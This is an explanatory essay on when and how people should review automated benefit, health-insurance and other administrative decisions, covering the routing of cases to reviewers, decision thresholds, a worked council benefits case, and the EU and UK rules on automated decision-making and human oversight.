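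The compensation scheme has again had to choose between fixed rules and individual assessment. The €30,000 minimum is deliberately over-inclusive, since it pays the same to a parent who lost €3,000 as to one who lost €25,000. For further losses, the state began by calculating each parent's actual damage, but it became clear that this would take another ten to twenty years. It now relies mainly on flat rates, with an individual calculation for parents whose losses those rates don't cover. In March 2026 the government told the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, that the flat rates would take account of how much a parent had repaid and for how long, with a dividing line at €2,000 a year. A parent who repaid €1,990 a year may feel much the same about that line as she did about the missing receipt, although a mistake now reduces her compensation instead of creating a debt.

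Parents can claim the flat rates through a government website or by telling their story to the foundation SGH, which uses it to work out an amount. According to Dagblad010's *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in* (2026), both routes follow the same principles, and the website can produce an offer in a month, while SGH takes three times as long. Four in five parents choose SGH. Some may distrust a government website after what happened to them, but many seem willing to wait for someone to listen. SGH settles about 300 claims a month and would need to settle at least 675 to finish on time.

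## Deciding which cases need a person

Many of the Dutch parents are waiting because they want to tell somebody their story and SGH has too few people to listen. Any organisation that reviews automated decisions has a similar shortage, so it has to work out which cases a person could decide better than the software.

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl imagined a formula for predicting whether a man will go to the cinema on a particular evening. Suppose it gives a 90% chance that he will go, based on his age, job and habits. Someone who knows that he has just broken his leg should disregard the formula, even if it generally predicts cinema visits better than they do, because it doesn't take the injury into account.

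A broken leg is easy to confirm and leaves little doubt about the outcome, unlike an impression that the man sounded tired on the phone. Meehl thought that people with a good formula should rarely overrule it. A broken leg is also too unusual to be worth including in the formula, like the death of a childminder, which affected 40 claims in 100,000.

### The most that context can add

There is an upper limit on how much a reviewer can gain from learning the context. Let x be the record, z the context and y the right outcome, with 1 for paying and 0 for refusing. Then:

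E[Var(y|x)] = E[Var(y|x,z)] + E[Var(E[y|x,z]|x)]

E means an average and Var means variance, the average squared distance from the average. The left-hand side is the squared error of the best possible prediction from the record alone. The first term on the right is the squared error that would remain if the reviewer also knew the context. The last term is the difference between the two, so learning the context can reduce the squared error by at most this amount. It is large when people with identical records turn out to have very different chances of qualifying once somebody asks about their situation.

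Of the 200 households with identical records, 150 should receive the benefit. The best prediction for each is 0.75, which gives an average squared error of 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875. Suppose a clerk phones them all and asks how many nights the child sleeps there. In 100 households the child is at home all week, and all of them qualify. In the other 100 the child has two homes, and 50 qualify. The squared error falls to zero in the first group and rises to 0.25 in the second, for an average of 0.125. The phone calls have removed 0.0625, or a third of the error.

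A clerk reduces error by that much only if she asks the right question and draws the right conclusion from the answer. If she misjudges the answer, she removes less error or adds some of her own.

### Testing whether experts know more than the record

An agency can't calculate the last term of the equation if it has never recorded the context, but it can test whether its staff are using relevant facts that are missing from the record. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) explains why comparing the accuracy of staff and software is not enough. In its simplest example, the outcome is the sum of X, U and random noise, and the software has only X. The last term is then the variance of U. An expert who knows U but considers only whether it is positive or negative can predict less accurately than the software, despite having information the software lacks.

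The researchers test directly whether an expert uses information that isn't in the record. They pair up cases with identical records and toss a coin for each pair to decide whether to swap the expert's two decisions. They count the errors in the shuffled decisions, then repeat the process 1,000 times. If the expert relied only on the record, the shuffled decisions should be about as accurate as the real ones. If the real decisions are more accurate than almost all the shuffled sets, the expert was using information from outside the record.

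Alur and colleagues applied the test to 3,617 emergency patients with bleeding in the digestive tract. Hospitals score these patients on nine characteristics, including pulse and blood pressure. The score leaves out whether a patient takes blood thinners, but a doctor can ask. The researchers counted an admission as correct if the patient needed urgent treatment to stop the bleeding or died within 30 days, and a discharge as wrong if the patient died or had to be readmitted within that time.

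The doctors knew something that the score lacked, though an agency that compared only overall success rates might let the score decide. The doctors' decisions were right 55% of the time. Admitting everyone with a score above 1 would have been right 60% of the time, and would have caught 98% of the patients who needed admission, against the doctors' 99%. But in 1,000 pairs of patients with identical characteristics, swapping the doctors' decisions between the two patients would have added errors in 42 pairs and removed errors in two, a gap that is very unlikely to be chance.

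The test does not account for the possibility that admitting a patient changes what happens to her. An agency that wanted to use it on benefit decisions would also need to establish the right answers independently, perhaps by reassessing a sample of cases in full. The doctors' extra knowledge made a visible difference in only 44 of 1,000 pairs, which does not justify letting them overrule the score whenever they like. The result suggests looking for the cases where that knowledge helps. Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, found that such cases can be identified in advance, even though algorithms often do better than people on average.

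### When new information should change the decision

Suppose software has stopped Marta's payment, and a reviewer who has spoken to her thinks there is a probability p that she is eligible. Let a be the cost of wrongly stopping a payment and b the cost of wrongly making one. Leaving the payment stopped has an expected cost of p × a, and restoring it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × b. The reviewer should therefore pay if:

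p > b / (a + b)

If the council considers a wrongly stopped payment three times as bad as a wrongly made one, the threshold is 1 / (3 + 1), or 25%. The reviewer should then restore the payment if she thinks the chance that Marta is eligible is above 25%, even if she thinks Marta is probably ineligible. This follows from the council's own view of the two mistakes. If the council finds the result too lenient, it should reconsider how it weighs them, which is a decision for policymakers rather than individual reviewers.

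Both costs depend on how long a mistake lasts. If staff can settle the case within a month, b is roughly one month's payment, less whatever the council can recover. About 46% of the families matched in HMRC's pilot were eligible. Without an early payroll check, the rule therefore favours paying families during the enquiry if a wrongful suspension is at least 1.2 times as costly as a wrongful payment over the same period.

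Under this rule, some information is also useless to a reviewer because it doesn't change any decisions. Before the clerk phoned the 200 households, each had a 75% chance of qualifying. Afterwards, the chance was 100% for those with a child at home all week and 50% for the rest. With a threshold of 25%, the council should pay all 200 with or without the calls, so the calls removed a third of the error but changed no decisions. If the council thought a wrongful payment twice as bad as a wrongful refusal, the threshold would be 67%, and the same calls would change 100 decisions.

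Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026) prove the general version of this in *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value*. The value of consulting a person equals the average gain from the decisions that her information changes. They illustrated this using software that examines chest X-rays for five conditions and five radiologists' opinions on 500 images. They judged each radiologist against the majority view of the other four. When a missed disease and a false alarm were treated as equally bad, a radiologist's opinion tended to be worth more on the images where it improved the prediction more, with an average correlation of 0.48. When a false alarm was treated as five times as bad as a missed disease, the connection disappeared, because the probability of disease had to exceed five-sixths to justify acting and rarely came close. Even among the tenth of cases where a radiologist and the software disagreed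 most, about 97% of the radiologist's opinions would not have changed the decision.

This affects which cases an organisation should review. With equal costs and time to review ten images in every hundred, Shah and colleagues obtained almost nine extra correct decisions by choosing the images where the radiologist's opinion was most likely to improve the decision. Choosing the images closest to the threshold gave about seven, choosing those where the radiologist would add the most information gave between four and five, and choosing at random gave four. The best method requires past data on how each reviewer responds to each kind of case, which many agencies will not have. They could reasonably start by reviewing the cases closest to the threshold.

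### Five routes to a reviewer

#### Every adverse decision

Sending every adverse decision to a person protects those with the most to lose and avoids relying on a selection method that could go wrong. But it misses mistakes in people's favour, such as an overpayment that becomes a debt two years later. It also takes a lot of staff time, and overloaded reviewers may start approving whatever the software proposes.

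Review doesn't help either if the reviewer has only the information the software had, as when HMRC's staff suspended payments without first checking the payroll records. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) argue in *Humans in the Loop* that policymakers often respond to an algorithm's weaknesses by adding a person, without considering how the person and the software will work together. They distinguish several jobs the person might do, including correcting errors, adapting a decision to an unusual situation and taking responsibility for the result. An agency that wants its reviewers to take exceptional circumstances seriously has to give them time to ask about those circumstances.

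#### Missing or conflicting fields

Software can easily find a blank address or two different figures for the same month's pay, and either is a good reason to involve a person. HMRC's comparison of travel and payroll records is a check of this kind. But such checks miss records that are complete, consistent and false, as Amir's would have been if he had applied as a single parent.

It also misses mistakes that two sources share. *Curating Merchant-Matching Training Data with Two Confidence-Gated Local LLM Judges* (2026) describes a process in which two language models match merchant descriptions to database records. The process sent 367 uncertain or disputed cases to a review queue. In 46 others, it wrongly accepted that no record matched, so nobody reviewing the queue would have found the mistake. Two further models found a correct match in 22 of those 46 cases between them, so adding more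 models would have been only a partial remedy.

A discrepancy is especially useful to a reviewer because it shows where to look. Chohlas-Wood (2026), in *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI*, simulated how much this could save in the US Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP, formerly food stamps). Under a 2025 law, states whose payment errors reach 6% of spending are due to pay part of the cost of the benefit from October 2027. The simulation compared two ways of choosing cases to check before payment. In one, a statistical model would rank cases by their risk of error. In the other, a language model would read each file and flag specific contradictions, such as a payslip that did not match the wages a caseworker had entered.

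Chohlas-Wood estimates that 27 jurisdictions began at or above 6%. Flags alone brought 19 of them below that level, risk scores alone brought 25, and both together brought 26. In jurisdictions where risk scores alone and the combination both got below 6%, risk scores alone typically took about seven times as much of reviewers' time as the combination.

Part of that saving comes from the assumptions. In the simulation, a reviewer takes five minutes to check a flag, 80% of flags are genuine, and she corrects 80% of those, which comes to nearly eight errors an hour. Without a flag, she takes ten minutes to search one part of a case, such as earned income, and has a 50% chance of correcting any error there, so she would correct at most three parts an hour even if every part contained an error. The combination remained cheaper in most places when Chohlas-Wood varied the assumptions one at a time,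 but nobody has yet shown that a language model can find these errors reliably in real files.

Flags can miss facts that an applicant leaves out. If she never mentions a second job, nothing in the file contradicts her, so there is nothing to flag. A risk score might still pick out her case because undeclared work is common among similar households, but the reviewer would then have to discover the job.

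#### Low confidence

Many statistical systems give each result a confidence score, and an organisation can send every result below a chosen score to a person. This works if the scores are calibrated, meaning that results scored at 90% are right about 90% of the time. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026) sets out a method for choosing the cutoff, but assumes that the scores are calibrated and that reviewers never make mistakes.

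Confident errors are the main danger, and digital rigidity tends to produce them. The cinema formula gave a 90% chance that the man would go, and it would have given the same figure if his leg had been in plaster, because nothing in the record would have changed. Even a well-calibrated formula can make this error, since it can be right on nine evenings in ten and still be wrong whenever his leg is broken.

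*JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports results for an AI system that judges the answers of other AI systems. On one set of 1,500 test questions, the system was at least 90% confident in 1,155 of its judgements, and only 24 of those were wrong. A reviewer who read only the other 345 judgements would have missed those 24, which made up 21% of the system's errors. On a harder set of 350 questions, such confident errors were only 12% of the total, mainly because the system reached 90% confidence on just 138 questions. A person would have had to review the other 212.

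#### Random samples

Of the five routes, only a random sample gives every kind of error a chance of reaching a reviewer, including kinds nobody has thought of. The state officials who run SNAP draw a random sample of households each month to measure the programme's error rate. State auditors then recheck the files, interview the households again and collect new information about their circumstances. This can reveal an undeclared job that a check of the file alone would miss.

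Reviewing a random sample is an inefficient way to correct individual cases, because most of the decisions in it are right. A small sample can also be falsely reassuring. Lonkar (2026) warns in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* that finding no errors in a sample does not mean the error rate is zero. If all 300 decisions in a sample are correct, the true rate could still be almost 1%, or nearly 10,000 mistakes a year in a system that makes a million decisions annually.

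#### The person's request

Letting people ask for a review brings in context that no field or score contains, because applicants know about circumstances such as a broken leg before anyone else does. It costs the organisation nothing until somebody asks. However, it misses people who do not realise that a decision is wrong or cannot face objecting, and it misses most mistakes in the applicant's favour.

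### Reviewing 5,000 decisions out of 100,000

Suppose a benefits agency makes 100,000 automated decisions a year, of which 2,000 are wrong. It sends 5,000 to reviewers because of missing fields, conflicts or low confidence, and these include 1,200 of the errors. The reviewers correct 70% of these errors (840) and wrongly change 3% of the 3,800 correct decisions (114). Both percentages are invented, and real reviewers may do better or worse. At ten minutes a case, the reviews take about 833 hours.

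The agency is left with 2,000 − 840 + 114 = 1,274 errors. Reviewers missed 360 of these and created 114. The other 800 never reached a reviewer, so even perfect reviewers would not have corrected them.

The table compares this with other ways of using the same reviewers.

| Decisions reviewed | Errors among them | Errors corrected | Correct decisions spoiled | Errors left | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
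| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2,000 | 0 |
| 5,000 chosen by routing | 1,200 | 840 | 114 | 1,274 | 833 |
| 5,000 chosen at random | 100 | 70 | 147 | 2,077 | 833 |
| All 100,000 | 2,000 | 1,400 | 2,940 | 3,540 | 16,667 |

Reviewing everything takes 20 times as long and leaves the agency with more errors than it started with. These reviewers reduce the number of errors only if more than about 4% of the cases they receive were decided wrongly. In practice, they might change fewer correct decisions to wrong ones in a random batch, where more of the cases are straightforward. But the table shows why having a person check every decision is not necessarily a safeguard.

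A simulation in *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026), a case study of environmental software, produced the same effect. Without review, 92.7% of decisions were correct. Sending doubtful cases to reviewers who were right 90% of the time reduced this to 91.3%, while reviewers who were right 95% of the time raised it to 93.6%. When a missed case cost 5 units, the process with review was slightly more expensive than automation alone, even before allowing for reviewers' mistakes. When a missed case cost 100 units, the process with review was 78% cheaper.

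Lonkar gives a rule for deciding whether a single case is worth reviewing. If q is the probability that the system is right, r the probability that the decision will be wrong after review, c the cost of the review and L the loss from a wrong decision, the organisation should review the case when:

q < 1 − r − c/L

After review, 474 of the 5,000 routed cases had wrong decisions, so r, the error rate after review, is about 9.5%. If ten minutes of a reviewer's time costs £5 and a wrong decision costs £200, the agency should review cases where the system has less than an 88% chance of being right. The system was right in 76% of the routed cases, so reviewing them was worthwhile. To estimate r, the agency has to record both the errors reviewers miss and the correct decisions they wrongly change. Lonkar recommends counting these two kinds of mistake separately.

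The agency in the example would not know about the 800 errors its routing missed, but it could estimate their number by checking a random sample of 2,000 of the 95,000 decisions that no reviewer saw. It should expect to find about 17 errors, which would suggest a total of roughly 800, though the true figure could plausibly be between 500 and 1,300. The estimate will be too low if the people checking the sample miss 30% of the errors, so they need more than ten minutes a case. If most of the 17 involve, say, a child with two homes, the agency can start routing such cases to a reviewer.

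### Waiting for people to appeal

Some laws rely heavily on review at the person's request. Where the EU's General Data Protection Regulation permits a fully automated decision with serious effects because the person consented or a contract required it, Article 22(3) gives the person a right to human intervention, to express a point of view and to contest the decision. *Conceptualising Contestability* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021) describes what can stop people from using such rights. US state governments have sometimes failed to tell people that an algorithm had made a decision about them, to explain it properly or to say how to appeal. Going to court takes money, time and some knowledge of the law.

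In US health insurance, few people appeal against refusals, even though appeals often succeed. Medicare Advantage plans are private plans within Medicare, the public programme mainly for people aged 65 and over. Almost all their members need the insurer's approval in advance for some kinds of treatment. According to *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), by the health policy organisation KFF, insurers wholly or partly refused 4.1 million requests in 2024. Patients or their doctors appealed against 11.5% of the refusals, and 80.7% of those appeals succeeded at least in part. The figures do not separate automated refusals from those a person made.

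That works out at about 470,000 appeals and 380,000 successes, with about 3.6 million refusals that nobody challenged. The success rate can't be used to estimate how many of those 3.6 million refusals were wrong, because the appealed cases were not a random selection. A doctor is more likely to appeal if the case is strong. The appeal may also include a document that was missing from the original request, in which case the insurer could have been right to refuse based on what it had.

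The extrapolation would be unreliable because appeal rates and outcomes differ so much between insurers. Members of Kaiser plans appealed 1.6% of refusals and won 51% of those appeals, while Centene members won 95.5% of theirs. In traditional Medicare, which is run by the government and requires advance approval for far fewer services, people appealed 6.4% of refusals in 2022 and won 28.7% of those appeals.

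The latest success rate for appeals is lower but not directly comparable. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) found that the six largest Medicare Advantage insurers reversed 67% of appealed refusals in 2025. That figure leaves out urgent requests and smaller insurers, and KFF weighted it by the number of members because insurers did not have to publish how many appeals they received. For the same reason, the new data don't show what share of refusals were appealed, and the 11.5% for 2024 remains the most recent figure.

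A random sample gives a much better estimate of how many refusals are wrong than the appeal success rate does. *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns*, a 2022 report by the US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG), used a random sample of 250 refusals that 15 large insurers issued in one week of June 2019. Coding experts examined every file, and doctors read the medical records in some of them. OIG estimated that 13% of the refused requests met Medicare's coverage rules. If the same share held in 2024, insurers would have wrongly refused about 530,000 requests. Applying the appeal success rate to every refusal would give 3.3 million.

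The 13% comes from a single week several years ago, and reviewing the existing file would not reveal a document that the doctor had forgotten to send. But the sample included patients who never appealed, and an appeal rate gives no information about them.

In Medicare Advantage, if an insurer upholds its own refusal on appeal, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer, without the patient having to ask again. KFF reports that the inspector general has suggested this may encourage insurers to look more carefully at the first appeal, which could help explain why they reverse more refusals than insurers in other programmes. But the automatic review starts only after somebody has appealed, so in 2024 it could not help with the 88.5% of refusals that nobody challenged.

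## Carrying out the review and correcting the system

A reviewer who receives a case through an appeal or a check can repeat the software's mistake if she looks only at the same fields and applies the same rules.

Suppose the council has been paying Dan, who lost his flat and sleeps on friends' sofas, £90 a week in hardship payments. Every month, software checks that he has an address in the area and no more than £6,000 in savings. This month he sends a photo of his bank statement, which shows a balance of £84.50, but the software misses the decimal point and records £8,450. His address field is blank because he told the council he had left the flat. The council wrote to ask for a new address within 14 days, but it sent the letter to the flat. The software stops his payments and issues a demand for the £360 he received over the last four weeks. Dan phones to object.

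### Seven steps for one claim

The reviewer first stops the harm by restarting the payment and putting the demand on hold, before she knows who is right. If the review takes a week, the council can lose at most £90 by paying Dan, while he could go without money for food if it doesn't. HMRC now keeps paying families while it waits for their replies. Comparing the possible losses can also favour a delay. If the software had approved a one-off payment of £9,000, she might do better to hold it for a day, since the council might never get the money back.

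Then she opens the photo itself and settles the question of the amount in a few seconds. She also reads the notes from Dan's earlier calls and looks up where the council sent its letter.

Next, she lists what the software used and what it lacked, so that she knows what to ask.

| What the software used | What the reviewer found | What she still doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Savings of £8,450 | A balance of £84.50 | Whether he has another account |
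| No address | A note that he has left his flat | Where he sleeps and where he can receive post |
| No reply within 14 days | The letter went to the old flat | Whether he ever saw it |

Dan can fill in the last column by phone. She asks where he slept each night last week. He spent four nights at a friend's flat inside the council's boundary and three at his sister's, a mile outside it. He has no other account, never saw the letter and can collect post from his friend. She ends by asking whether anything else about his situation matters, because her list covers only the gaps she has thought of.

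Once the savings figure is correct, the savings rule needs no interpretation. The address rule does, because its drafters had people with one home in mind. The reviewer therefore has to decide what the rule is for. The council wants to support its own residents and to prevent anyone from claiming in two places. Dan spends most nights in the area, and the neighbouring council confirms that he has no claim there, so paying him serves both aims. If national law required a registered address, the reviewer would have to apply the rule as written and report the problem to someone who can change it.

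She then records her reasons: "Balance misread from photo: £84.50, not £8,450. Sleeps in area four nights in seven. No claim elsewhere." She selects "amount misread" and "no fixed address" from a short list of causes so that colleagues can search for similar cases. Her reason for accepting Dan without an address matters most, because the next reviewer with a claimant like him should be able to reach the same result.

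Finally, she tells Dan by phone and text that his payment will continue, he owes nothing, and the software misread his balance. She also tells him how to challenge anything he disagrees with. A message saying only that the council had "reviewed your case and updated our records" would leave him wondering about the £360, and he wouldn't know to watch for the same mistake next month.

### What the reviewer needs

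The whole review might take 25 minutes. An equally conscientious reviewer could have confirmed the decision if she had lacked the evidence, time, training, authority or confidence to change it.

If her screen shows only a balance of £8,450 and a limit of £6,000, the decision looks correct. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, has draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM) that covers this problem. Its *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026) advises organisations to give reviewers the original facts as well as the data the system used, and to make them consider any new evidence from the person.

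If she has five minutes a case, she can open the photo but can't phone Dan, so she corrects the amount and refuses him for having no address. Lack of time also encourages automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output without enough scrutiny. Kazim and Tomlinson (2023) review the research in *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review* and report that this bias is more likely when people have several tasks at once or when the output is hard to check. It can happen even if they don't much trust the system. Having too little to do may also encourage it, so a quiet job approving routine cases isn't ideal either.

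An untrained reviewer may not know that the software sometimes loses decimal points, and may see no reason to open the photo. A general warning that computers make mistakes is unlikely to help much. In one experiment that Kazim and Tomlinson describe, explaining why an automated aid might err made people trust it more, even when the trust was unwarranted. Practising on the council's own past mistakes, and then seeing the correct answers, would at least show reviewers where to look.

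A reviewer without authority may see that Dan has £84.50 and still be unable to restart his payment. She might have to send the case to a manager who has not spoken to him. Or she might invent an entry that makes the software pay, as staff in Colorado did, which helps one claimant but hides the fault from the people who could fix it.

The last requirement is that the reviewer should not be penalised for changing a decision. Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019) summarises the regulator's view that reviewers must be confident of this. Extra work can also be a penalty. If agreeing with the software takes one click but disagreeing takes a page of explanation and a supervisor's signature, a reviewer with 30 cases waiting will soon learn to agree. Some extra effort is reasonable, because reviewers also change right decisions to wrong ones. The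 council could ask for two sentences of reasons either way, which would make agreeing and disagreeing equally easy.

### Forgiving honest mistakes

Dan missed the 14-day deadline through no fault of his own. If the letter had reached him but he had put it aside while seriously ill, the mistake would have been his, and the record would accurately show that he had not replied.

Ranchordás proposes that authorities should have a duty to forgive and assist people in exceptional circumstances, such as severe illness or extreme poverty. An official might excuse a missed deadline, allow more time for evidence or hold another hearing. The authority could also take on the burden of proving what its software had detected, instead of making a vulnerable person disprove it. Officials would decide each case according to what was proportionate.

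She draws on recent law in two countries. In 2018 France gave people a right to make a mistake once when dealing with the administration. In 2020 the Dutch Council of State accepted that special circumstances can excuse a government portal user who misses an appeal deadline. In that case, the notice had appeared under an inconspicuous "other information" tab.

Ranchordás also wants people to have meaningful contact with officials. She thinks a life-changing decision calls for more than an automated email, though she does not argue for a right to deal with a person every time. Her suggestions include effective helplines and offline alternatives for people who can't use the website. To show that a phone number alone is not enough, she cites a US court's account of Michigan's unemployment agency, which failed to answer more than 90% of the calls to its helpline while using MiDAS to accuse people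 of fraud.

Critics of empathy in law object that it leads to unequal treatment. For example, two people might miss the same deadline, and only the one who tells the more moving story would get her money. Critics also object that officials would have wider discretion, that results would be harder to predict, and that some officials might use empathy as an excuse to favour people they know.

Ranchordás considers the objection only partly right. A 2017 study she cites, by Jensen and Pedersen, found that empathy affects officials' discretionary decisions, but how much depends on several other things, including how they balance a client's concerns against administrative ones. Other research she cites suggests that the limits of officials' discretion also shape how they use empathy. She concludes that clear rules can guide its use. The duty she proposes would mainly require authorities to investigate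 more carefully, including whether the person could have acted differently. She accepts that authorities would need further guidance on when the duty applies.

Her reply is persuasive about investigation but less so about forgiveness. In the same study, officials' empathy often depended on citizens' attitude towards them, so a frightened or angry claimant might well receive less. The French right to make a mistake largely avoids this problem because it allows everyone one mistake, whoever handles the file. But Ranchordás warns that little is known outside France about how the right works in practice, and that it may raise expectations too high.

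Strict deadlines are not perfectly equal either, since a 14-day deadline for answering a letter leaves much less time for someone without a letterbox. The council could automatically excuse every claimant's first missed deadline and let a reviewer judge illness and similar reasons. It could then give the same anonymised files to two reviewers and see how often they disagree. If they disagree often, the council needs clearer guidance or a rule.

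### What the law requires in December 2026

#### The EU's Article 22

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. An organisation can take such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. According to European guidance quoted by the ICO, where the person can demand human intervention, the reviewer must have the authority and capability to change the decision.

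An organisation might try to avoid Article 22 by having a clerk sign off every result. The Court of Justice of the European Union made this harder in December 2023, in a case about the German credit-scoring company SCHUFA. A lender had refused somebody a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied a number and that the lender had made the decision. The court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the applicant could have been unable to use Article 22 against either company. The ruling concerned a score that one company sold to another, but it makes relying on a person who nearly always follows the software risky for any organisation.

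The European Commission has proposed amending Article 22. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, describes the current article as a prohibition with limited exceptions. According to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), an early draft from the Council of the EU, which represents the member states, appeared to drop the amendment. The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026) but still had to negotiate with the European Parliament. The existing Article 22 applies until the Council and Parliament agree on a new law.

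#### The UK's new rules

The UK has already relaxed its version. Its old Article 22 allowed solely automated decisions only in the same three situations, as Computer Weekly's *Regulating automated decision making in the Data Use and Access Bill* explains. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced it with Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect on 5 February 2026, according to Leiu's *Automated decision-making* (2026). Organisations may now automate most significant decisions if they inform the person about the decision and allow her to comment on it, obtain human intervention and contest it. Tighter restrictions remain for sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnicity.

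These safeguards apply only to decisions taken without "meaningful human involvement", so a great deal depends on what that means. The Act leaves the phrase largely undefined and lets the government settle particular cases by regulation. ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) sets out a five-part test. The person involved should:

- review the decision while it can still change
- be able to influence the outcome
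- have the discretion and authority to alter it
- have suitable training and qualifications
- take into account the relevant data and factors

The test applies to every decision. Spot checks are not enough, because they leave the remaining cases unreviewed. Someone who only designed the system or entered the data does not count as a reviewer.

The ICO's list of criteria omits reviewers' workload and penalties for disagreeing with the software. A council could formally meet the criteria while giving each reviewer three minutes a case and criticising anyone who often disagreed. The ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) explains that the guidance is a consultation draft which will inform a statutory code of practice. The ICO describes its criteria as non-exhaustive, so the final version could still add both factors. In a draft impact assessment published in May, the ICO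 (2026) also found evidence that organisations apply meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

A more serious difficulty is defining what counts as a decision. Under the ICO's draft guidance, a decision requires some evaluation of personal information, not just applying a rule that a person has already set. The draft's example of applying a rule is a business that accepts some payment cards and rejects others. The council could argue that its software did the same when it compared Dan's balance with a fixed limit, and that the new safeguards therefore don't apply. But the draft also treats refusing somebody a benefit as a significant decision. The final guidance should resolve this, because simple rules can do as much damage as complicated scores.

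When the safeguards do apply, the organisation must respond to a challenge without undue delay and within a month. It can take two more months if the case is complex or the person has made several requests. A month's wait would cost Dan at least £360 in missed payments, so a council that met the deadline could still do him serious harm.

British public bodies also have older duties under administrative law. Kazim and Tomlinson point out that an official may unlawfully restrict her discretion if she follows an automated prompt without thinking, and may breach a duty of inquiry if she fails to find out the relevant facts. These duties could help somebody like Dan even if a court decided that the savings rule fell outside data protection law. As of 2023, though, the courts had not applied them to automation bias.

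#### Article 14 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act will require companies that supply high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Under *Article 14* of the Act, overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, and disregard or reverse that output. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias.

Article 14 does not yet apply. Under an amending law on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, it will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include deciding who is eligible for public benefits, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Most systems already in use by those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A benefits agency with an older system may therefore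 have more than three years to prepare.

Even then, Article 14 will require only that people can oversee a system, which does not guarantee that they notice its mistakes. The Act's introductory text also excludes software that only carries out rules written by people, so the Act would probably not have covered the income averaging behind Robodebt.

### Finding everyone affected by the same fault

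Dan has his payment back, but the software could misread his statement again next month. It could also have misread other people's. With the decimal point missing, anyone with more than £60 in the bank appears to have more than £6,000.

Suppose the supplier updated the image-reading software on 1 March, and the council has since used it on 1,400 bank statements. Staff search for balances about 100 times higher than the month before and find 60. They check all 60 photos and find that the software misread 38. Of the 38 people affected, 31 lost their payments. The other seven had so little money that even the wrong balance was below the limit, as when £12.40 became £1,240. The council should correct their records too, because another department might use them. Staff should also check a random 100 of the remaining 1,340 photos, since some misread balances may not fit the pattern they searched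 for.

If only three of the 31 had complained, correcting just those three cases would repeat the Australian department's response to tribunal rulings on Robodebt. If the 31 lost an average of three weeks' payments, the council owes them £8,370. It should pay without waiting for them to apply, cancel any demands, and ask whether the missing money caused other costs, such as overdraft charges. It also has to correct any information it sent elsewhere, because a debt collector with a copy of the old demand may keep pursuing Dan long after the council has cleared him.

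The two faults in Dan's case need different repairs. The supplier can fix the missing decimal point, and the council can add a check that compares each balance with the previous month's. The address rule is a policy matter, so the reviewer should not rewrite it alone. Policymakers might decide that a person without a fixed address lives wherever she spends most nights, and add a field for that.

Before switching the automatic decisions back on, staff should run Dan's case and the other 30 through the repaired system. They should also include some people who really do have £8,450, because a broken check that approved everybody would pass a test of only wrongly refused claimants.

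The repair may take weeks, and until it's done the council shouldn't let the software stop anyone's payment based on a photographed balance. Pausing that step can be inconvenient, but with every further wrong decision, the council will have another person to find and repay.

### What to measure

The easiest figure to collect is the override rate, the share of reviewed cases in which the reviewer departs from the software's result. On its own, the rate is a poor measure of the quality of the review. Suppose two councils each review 1,000 decisions, and neither council's reviewers change a correct decision to a wrong one.

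| | Northtown | Southtown |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions before review | 20 | 200 |
| Wrong decisions corrected | 20 | 20 |
| Override rate | 2% | 2% |
| Wrong decisions after review | 0 | 180 |

Northtown has good software and attentive reviewers, while Southtown's reviewers miss nine errors in ten. A manager who saw only the override rate could not tell the two councils apart. A high rate is also ambiguous, because some of the changes may be wrong. In the earlier example, reviewers changed the decision in 954 of 5,000 routed cases (19%), and 114 of those changes were mistakes.

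To tell Northtown from Southtown, an independent person has to decide a random sample of the reviewed cases again, with enough time to contact the people concerned. Among 100 decisions that reviewers left unchanged in each town, this person should find no errors in Northtown and about 18 in Southtown. A council can also put a few cases with known errors into the reviewers' ordinary work, as long as the reviewers know that this happens and nobody loses money because of it. It shouldn't set a target for the override rate, since reviewers could reach it by changing correct decisions.

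A low rate may also have legal consequences. The ICO said in 2019 that decisions may legally count as solely automated if reviewers routinely agree with the system and can't show that they have genuinely assessed its output. The two sentences of reasons for each decision would help Northtown show that its reviewers had done this. In Southtown, the same sentence pasted into 980 files would suggest that reviewers had not.

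The council should keep a separate count of how often it reverses a decision after someone challenges it. The ICO's draft guidance treats regular reversals as a possible sign of a fault in the system. The causes that reviewers record can show where the fault is. If they record "amount misread" for half the reversals in a month, staff should check the image-reading software before they retrain anyone. A low number of reversals is only weak evidence that the system works, so the council also needs to keep checking a random sample of all its automated decisions.

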